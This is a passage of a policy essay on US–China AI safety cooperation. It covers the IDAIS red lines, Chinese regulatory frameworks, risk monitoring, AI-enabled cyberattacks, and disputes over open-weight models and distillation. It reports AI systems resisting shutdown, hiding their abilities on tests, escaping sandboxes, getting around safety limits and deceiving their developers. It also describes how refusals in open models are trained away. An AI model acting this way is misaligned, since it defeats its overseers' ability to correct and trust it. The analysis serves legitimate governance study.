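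A catastrophe requires all four premises to hold, and by late 2026 the evidence for them was uneven. Real systems had shown unintended aims and misleading behaviour in tests, but no AI system was publicly known to have kept running for long against a determined effort to stop it.

### The Beijing red lines

Scientists from China and the West first warned together about loss of control at the opening IDAIS meeting, near Oxford in October 2023. In their statement, they warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

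IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced in Beijing on 10–11 March, proposed five red lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The statement is short, and its meaning depends heavily on individual words.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The scientists included creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so this line also applies to an AI that helps write its successor's training code. Such an AI does not cross the line if engineers choose the goal, review the code and start the training run, because they have then given both approval and assistance.

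The red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval gets harder to apply as AI does more of the development work. National Law Review cites one leading developer whose AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to its code base by May 2026, and led 26% of its internal research and development tasks by August. ITmedia's Japanese explainer *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* separates three stages. In the first, AI writes code and people decide what to do with it, which the red line plainly allows. In the last, AI runs the whole cycle of improvement, which the red line plainly forbids. The middle stage is harder to classify. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude spent five days proposing and testing ideas for alignment research, after people had set the question and the scoring method. The copies were not redesigning Claude, but if they had been, people would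 have approved the project at the start and none of the individual steps. The red line doesn't specify whether that counts as explicit approval, or whether a manager can approve changes that no one at the company still understands.

The word "able" causes another difficulty because the line, read literally, forbids the ability even if the system never uses it. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself just by downloading a public file and renting a computer, so a strict reading would rule out publishing the weights of any competent agent. Some of the Chinese signatories' companies publish the weights of their models.

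**Power seeking.** No AI system should "unduly increase its power and influence". Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing server, and the agent gives itself administrator rights because the repair requires them. Most engineers would want to know about this increase in power, but some would call it reasonable. Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether it was undue. TC260 describes models that obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation. This criterion is easier to test, because an auditor can check what the operator authorised.

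**Assisting weapon development.** This line forbids AI from substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or from violating the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. It is mainly about misuse. The scientists wrote of "actors" and made no exception for states, so an American or Chinese government laboratory that used AI to design a better nuclear warhead would cross the line. Either government seems very unlikely to agree to that.

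Under the red line on cyberattacks, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This is hard to apply to a model that a bank uses to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses, because the model needs the forbidden ability to do its job. Banning such a model would deprive defenders of their best tool, but allowing it because the bank gave permission would make the red line a limit on actions rather than abilities, despite its wording.

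**Deception.** No AI system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other red lines. A model that does badly on one test of dangerous abilities because it has recognised the test may not count as consistently deceptive. A model that did this on every test would count, but the testers would see only reassuring scores. They can catch a deceptive model only if its deception fails at least once, so this red line is the most important of the five for enforcement, and violations of it are the hardest to observe.

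The scientists partly addressed this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Suggested forms of evidence were rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to limit access to world markets to countries whose rules had passed an international audit. They said developers and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

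The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach red lines, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, but seven outside reviewers assigned the index's grades, and the changes to the pledges appear in the companies' own published policies.

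On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Two months later, the Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed the same subject. Both accounts may be accurate. An official loses nothing by praising eminent guests but might lose a great deal by accepting a limit in talks with the United States, and different officials may have attended the two meetings.

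### The Shanghai statement on deception

After a meeting in Venice, IDAIS gathered in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 to discuss deception and alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend). The scientists had treated deception as something to prevent when they met in Beijing, but in Shanghai they said it had begun, writing that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

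A model has the capability to mislead its developers if it can do so when instructed, and the propensity if it tends to do so without such an instruction. Propensity is far more worrying. According to the organisers' summary (IDAIS, 2025), the signatories relied on a growing body of published evidence and presented several examples and case studies. They ran no experiments of their own. Case studies can establish that a behaviour occurs, which is enough to support a claim about "some" systems, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Measuring that would require large samples of models' normal work.

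The scientists said developers should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They asked countries to agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked researchers to build safety into systems from the start.

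The new red lines concern actions, while three of the five from Beijing concern what a system is able to do. This avoids some of the difficulties with the bank's security tester and the open-weight agent, since neither breaks a rule merely by being capable. But warning comes later, because inspectors can confirm a forbidden action only after a system has taken it, whether in a test or in real use, while an ability can show up in a laboratory before a model is released.

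Scientists' proposals for verification also have to contend with distrust between the governments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before release, and design independent checks that do not expose a model's weights or trade secrets. Dong wants mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile, but concedes that politics would still affect where the red lines go and whose test data count. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that Hinton suggested a looser arrangement, in which each country does its own research on making AI beneficial and shares the results with everyone. His plan assumes that these results would not also help a rival build stronger models, a risk that worries Guest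 and Williams.

The signatories give some idea of how far these views had spread in China. They include a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, two research scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two senior people from CAICT, one of them Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute. Four months later, CAICT published its own ranking of AI risks, with loss of control near the bottom.

### How Chinese official texts changed

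China had warned of this danger before the Geneva talks. In July 2023, its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, according to MIRI. So the Chinese response in Geneva, if the American account is right, did not reflect settled doctrine. Chinese officials had no detailed description of the risk in 2024.

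In September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Version 1.0 already included a scenario in which a self-aware AI competes with people for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to that scenario and introduced a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the regulator's website, reported by China Daily. He called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent individual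 risks.

CAICT's 58-page report of November 2025 expressed less concern about loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots got medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, though the harm is fairly low. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence got "medium-low" priority because CAICT judged them very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

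CAICT's ranking method is sensible for problems that a regulator can fix after they appear. It works badly for irreversible harms, since by the time the technology matures it may be too late to prepare. The ranking doesn't contradict the statement that Wei Kai signed in Shanghai. He could believe both that today's models sometimes undermine their developers' controls and that a takeover by a far stronger system is remote. He also signed as an individual, while CAICT was advising on what to govern first.

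Others in China wanted stronger powers immediately. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the law should let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting risky experiments. Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

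On 13 May 2026, as Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published an essay on how the two countries might coexist. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CICIR argued that loss of control could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social fields, and that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework. It cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model. CICIR's claim was broader than CAICT's but less precise, with no estimate of likelihood. CICIR studies foreign policy, and its essay argued for a dialogue with Washington. Loss of control was a useful risk to cite in making that case because it threatens both countries and neither has to accuse the other in order to discuss it.

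Chinese regulators were meanwhile addressing AI agents already in use. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents. Under their policy, according to CNA, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real outside systems, as models had recently done.

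Version 3.0 of the framework followed on 14 September. It classes the reports of models that resisted shutdown and hid their abilities as unexpected autonomous behaviour. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 also calls for study of shared norms on catastrophic risks. The earlier versions had described the danger as a future one. A Chinese official who now called it purely theoretical would contradict his government's guidance.

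That guidance is not binding. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law was asked about this on the state broadcaster's interview programme (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen answered that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents.

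Chinese officials also put access to chips and software under *anquan*. TC260's framework names innovation and development as the first priority. Among the risks inherent in AI, it lists countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, a plain reference to the United States. Export controls, which the Chinese delegation turned to in Geneva, now appear in the same official catalogue as models that resist shutdown.

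Experts and regulators had the phrase "always under human control" before Xi used it. TC260 included it in version 2.0 in September 2025, as the extracts in Tsinghua CISS's glossary show. Xi used it in Shanghai in July 2026, where he also said, in MIRI's quotation, that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) repeated the phrase, and version 3.0 then reused most of the sentence around it. Xi's use of the phrase made it politically safe for officials to raise concerns about loss of control, but left unclear which humans should have control (the user, the company or the state) and what to do when those three disagree.

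This change came partly because the same people work in both places. MIRI notes that the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety body, include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all of whom have signed IDAIS statements. The Carnegie Endowment calls its creation a victory for a group that had long warned about catastrophic risks. The models' behavior probably mattered more, since the sharpest official language came after the sandbox escapes of summer 2026. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before those escapes, said Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but were still undecided about it.

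### The range of American views

The most alarmed Americans work, or recently worked, at the leading companies. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, said people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model or survey. He knows the systems well, but his profession attracts people who were already worried.

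Other Americans doubt the argument's premise about resistance. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. They argue that organisations usually extend a machine's authority gradually, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would tend to fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. The obvious weakness in this reasoning is that a system that behaved well only while people were watching could pass the small jobs. Vice President Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" expressed a different sort of scepticism. He was talking about the disadvantage of being cautious in a competition, which exists whether or not the danger is real.

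The two governments have partly exchanged positions since Geneva. In May 2026 Scott Bessent said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, a concern about misuse. Around the same time CICIR, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University all named loss of control as a subject for the two countries. Bessent's description was brief and did not exclude other topics, and the Chinese writers do not set their government's agenda. Still, American negotiators are unlikely to have to persuade the Chinese side that the risk exists.

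Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The differences within each country look at least as large. Zeng Yi said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. His view is much closer to Hubinger's than to CAICT's. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as governable through standards and state oversight. Their view has some overlap with that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would want far less state involvement.

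When Anthropic's chief executive and others called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Chinese state newspapers China Daily and Global Times attacked the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", then said a day later that safeguards must prevent AI from "getting out of control". The ministry thus accepts the risk but rejects a remedy that American companies would design.

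### Concordia AI's monitoring results

Concordia AI has tracked the risks of Chinese and American models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform since late 2025. It calculates a "risk index" for each of four areas (cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control) based on what a model can do and how safely it behaves. A weak model with poor safeguards may therefore have a lower risk index than a strong one with decent safeguards.

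*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the results of the first round, which looked back over a year:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index recorded |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risk | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical risk | 17% |

These figures track the highest index any model had reached to date, which can only rise or stay level. One reckless release is enough to raise it, so the 50% increase does not mean that the typical model became 50% riskier. Results varied a good deal between model families. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, but rose sharply on loss of control for xAI's Grok. American companies therefore had both the best results and the clearest problem on this measure. Models that reason step by step before answering were much more capable than those that don't, but about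 equally safe, which pushes the index up.

The 2026 rounds were less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and easily check that it does, but have no equally simple test for what it will do when it believes no one is watching. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so the new numbers may not be directly comparable with the old.

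Reviews of the companies' own plans reach a similar conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most developers describing open research questions instead of a plan. The Future of Life Institute's index graded nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and none scored above C- for "existential safety", the category with the lowest grades. The two Chinese companies did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. Those four were graded on what they chose to publish, so a low grade may partly reflect limited disclosure.

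## Cyberattacks by non-state actors and the spread of capable models

An AI system can help cause a catastrophe while under human control. For example, it may follow a criminal's instructions to break into a hospital's computers.

Software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break into a computer or take it over, and then move through the network to something worth stealing or switching off. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a few highly skilled criminals. New AI models are becoming able to do their work, starting with finding the flaws.

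A small group with a capable model might do what once took a state's hackers. One flaw in a widely used program could let the group into hundreds of hospitals, banks or power companies. An attack on a single hospital can kill patients, but society-wide harm would take many such attacks at once, or a long failure of a service that others depend on, such as electricity.

The scenario's weakest assumption is that a small group could carry out the attack. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a threat consists of a model, a user and the user's resources. When Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, it had a team of security experts and an enormous amount of computing power as well as the new model. A gang that gets hold of a similar model lacks both, though it would need fewer experts if AI agents took over most of their work.

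### Mythos as a turning point

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had found old software flaws, including some in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, with no Chinese institution among them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

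Before Mythos, the Trump administration had shown little interest in talking to China about AI. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May that he had urged the incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue but found it unenthusiastic. He said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the newspaper that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes American press reports that the May summit's agenda included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, though neither government confirmed this.

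Mythos changed the governments' priorities more than it changed the experts' views. Members of both delegations to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already written Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, which came out in January, more than two months before Anthropic announced the model.

Cybercrime is a good first topic for the two governments because both can see themselves as victims. Mythos-class models find flaws in operating systems and browsers that people use in both countries, and a gang seeking ransom has no reason to spare either. Each country would also suffer from an attack on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*,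 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS said the proposed alert system required both sides to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities", without first having to establish strategic trust.

But each government also suspects the other of being the attacker. Project Glasswing can look to Beijing like a private arrangement that lets America's friends repair their computers first. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

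### The London statement and its forecast

IDAIS held its fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April, ten days after the Mythos announcement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four conveners, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, as signatories. All four are AI researchers, so their signatures are better evidence of what models can do than of how well a power company can defend itself.

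Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The scientists forecast that, on current trajectories, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year (by April 2027). They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. They added that biological misuse would soon follow.

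Most of their remedies were meant to give defenders time. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber ability, and any model above one would have to be tested, and perhaps delayed, before release. The scientists wanted a "legal compact" to back this up because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Trusted defenders would get the most capable models first, and other users would have to prove their identity. The scientists also asked governments to build their own capacity to test models, share signs of attacks across borders and harden critical infrastructure. Over the longer term, they wanted public money for replacing old systems and rewriting code in languages that prevent common memory errors.

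Early access for defenders is probably the most useful of these measures and the hardest to share. The scientists said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, but Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington. Chinese users still benefit when the maker of a widely used program fixes it, but American defenders are unlikely to check software that only Chinese banks use.

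The two versions of the statement do not always match. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The statement includes no calculation for either pair of numbers, so they are best read as emphasis.

The forecast makes two claims that can be tested separately, one about who has access to the abilities and one about what damage follows. By the autumn, access had widened considerably, as predicted. On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, which American and British government testers had just examined. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working exploits.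 Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models reached it 20 times on average.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a real hospital with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

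Ordinary criminals can attack a small, weakly defended company, so Kimi K3 did not fulfil the forecast. But only three months after the London meeting, anybody could download an agent that sometimes completed a day's expert work without help. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts GLM-5.3 close to the American models. The scientists' forecast is also easier to defend because it refers to "certain" state-level abilities without specifying which.

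Damage is harder to compare with the forecast. An attack in autumn 2026 would support the claim about state-level abilities only if AI let attackers with few resources do something that used to take a state. The July intrusion at Hugging Face does not meet that test because, although The Straits Times reported that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents carried it out themselves, one of the richest AI companies in the world was running them. More frequent or faster attacks of familiar kinds would fit the scientists' warning of damage without confirming the claim. Victims usually see the intrusion but not the attacker's instructions to a model, so they often cannot tell how much of the work the AI did.

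### Keeping models from criminals, or forbidding particular attacks

After the May summit, Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Xiao's protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" would restrict how people use such models rather than who has access to them.

Each proposal suits the country it comes from. The leading American companies can decide who uses their closed models, but nobody can keep China's open-weight models away from non-state actors. If Bessent meant his remark literally, China would have to stop openly releasing its best models, while those releases could continue under Xiao's lists.

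A negative list names what is forbidden and allows everything else. China already uses such lists to bar foreign investors from certain industries. For cyberattacks, the two governments might first agree that hospitals, water supplies and air traffic control deserve protection. They would then list forbidden acts, such as using an AI agent to disable a hospital's network, and each would promise to stop people from committing them from its own territory. The lists would be voluntary, so a government that broke its word would face no set penalty. After an attack, though, the victim could point to the list and ask the other government for help, and would learn something if it refused.

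Xiao discusses the lists as a way to deal with non-state actors, but criminals would not follow a diplomatic agreement, and hacking a hospital is already illegal in both countries. A list would add something only if the governments accepted duties themselves, either to police their own hackers or to restrain their own agencies, and both are difficult.

A government has to identify hackers before it can police them. If a group in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers and shut down a bank in Shanghai, the traffic would come from the United States. Chinese investigators would need the American server company's records to identify the attackers, just when they had most reason to suspect America.

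The London statement defines non-state actors differently in English and Chinese. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities", while the Chinese footnote refers to actors whom no government has authorised. A private company that hacks under a contract with an intelligence service could be a non-state actor under the English definition but not under the Chinese one, because a government authorised it. Both sides could therefore sign a list about non-state actors and still disagree about whether it covers this company.

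State hacking is the bigger obstacle. A spy copying a power company's files and a saboteur planning to cut off the electricity may break in the same way and stay in the same computers for months. If the list forbids only the damage, neither government can object until it is too late to prevent it. Forbidding any entry to protected systems would require both governments' intelligence services to give up targets they probably value. Earlier experience is also an obstacle, because Washington now believes, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the agreements it reached with Beijing in cybersecurity negotiations under President Obama put American companies at a disadvantage.

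These problems make a narrow list more promising than a broad one. Neither government would lose much by promising not to attack a children's hospital, and a violation would be easier to recognise than a violation of a rule against spying. China Daily quotes an expert named Teng who would limit cooperation to shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors and the protection of critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with even less. They would have technical experts compare how they test models and reduce the risks, and would leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust.

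### The dispute over open-weight models

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block an account or withdraw the model altogether. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that the company had released three days earlier, and Anthropic withdrew both models. The government later lifted the order for Fable 5. Users of an open-weight model run their own copies, so the developer can't monitor their requests or block their access.

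Developers can train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train the refusals away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody can contain these models after release and that users can adapt them to get around their built-in safeguards. In London, the IDAIS scientists called frontier open-weight releases "irreversible" and said that safeguards inside models, particularly open-weight ones, were fragile and routinely bypassed.

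UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards, even left in place, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. The weaker Chinese model may therefore be more useful to a criminal.

Defenders have to prepare in the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's view that they have "a short window to prepare". Clark's company, Anthropic, sells closed models, but the estimate is the institute's. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, put Kimi K3 about six months behind the leading American models. Its writers, who had spoken to AI researchers in China, suspected that neither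 the Chinese nor the American government would be happy once everyone could use powerful hacking tools.

*Red Lines* (2026), an American policy report, treats advanced Chinese AI as a growing threat to national security. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and emphasises that they release these systems with open weights.

One Chinese reply is that few people can use the largest models. A senior Z.ai engineer interviewed for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the one actor with enough, already has better models. Webster agrees that running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),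 according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The argument holds for a lone amateur but is much weaker for a criminal group that can rent or steal computing time, and it gets weaker as hardware becomes cheaper and smaller models improve.

The more important Chinese arguments are about dependence. Cheung and Wang summarise an article in which Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei argue that a country relying on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose service whenever the owner chooses. A domestic closed model would solve the first two problems but not the third. With the weights, a ministry, bank or army can run the model offline and test it on secret data. The June order against Anthropic is a good example of the risk of dependence, since foreign customers lost a model within days of its release for reasons unrelated to them.

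Openness also helps China compete. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers design for them, which reduces the effect of American chip controls. Chinese officials also present open models as a gift to poorer countries. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that China benefits too, because countries that take the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said his company has to be open to enter the American market because customers there do not trust a Chinese company's online service.

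Open-weight models can also help defenders. Chinese institutions could not join Project Glasswing, so a model they can download may be the best one they can get for finding flaws in their own systems. A Z.ai model helped contain the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face. The Wire China points out that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard, without trusting the developer or the other government. That would be valuable in an agreement between rivals. Researchers can also examine a model that criminals already have, though that is less reassuring.

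Positions on open models vary within each country. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value", while ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute. According to Lawfare, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. The danger may still be real, but a Chinese official has grounds to wonder whether American concern about hackers is partly concern about cheap competitors. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore keep China's open-source policy out of the official talks and discuss only how to make open models more secure.

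### The distillation dispute

American officials also say that Chinese companies copied some of these abilities from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies' terms of use generally forbid competitors from distilling their models.

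In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation that also stripped out security measures, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, went further. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

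According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They got around geographical restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would notice. They also collected the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. It also reported the agencies' claim that distillation strengthens China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

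China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a "neutral technical means" that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies, but offered constructive talks in the same statement. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) printed a translation in which the ministry also says the charge has no legal basis. Much of this reply defends distillation itself, and it responds less convincingly to the specific claim that companies hid their identities to break another company's rules.

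The best-known American accusation was also weak. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, officials alleged that Moonshot had trained it on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. "Open source is not open season on American IP," Bessent said. Moonshot denied it. Just Security calls the allegation "technically weak" and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had appeared too late to have much effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and soon had to withdraw it, which left Moonshot very little time to use it. Dean Ball also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's quality, although his employer, OpenAI, would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals. But these doubts concern only one model, and the agencies' accusations go back to 2024.

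For cybersecurity, the safeguards missing from a distilled model matter more than who owns the answers it was trained on. A developer can reproduce an American model's skill at writing exploits without its refusals or the monitoring around it, and then publish the result. But a company that trains a capable model independently and publishes it without safeguards creates the same danger. Stopping distillation would slow the spread of hacking ability, but it would not solve the problem of open weights.

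Identity checks and monitoring for unusual bulk requests can expose both a company copying a model and a gang planning an attack. The London scientists recommended such measures against criminals. China might accept them for that purpose but resent them as a barrier to its companies. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that unofficial talks in Shanghai and Beijing that summer had been "very substantive" and reinforced her view that the countries had a lot in common on AI. The participants could say so in private while their governments threatened sanctions and countermeasures.

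### Chinese limits on releases and exports

Chinese regulators had recognised the risk of open models before Kimi K3. Version 2.0 of China's safety framework warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). As a remedy, it proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, which Carnegie found unsatisfying.

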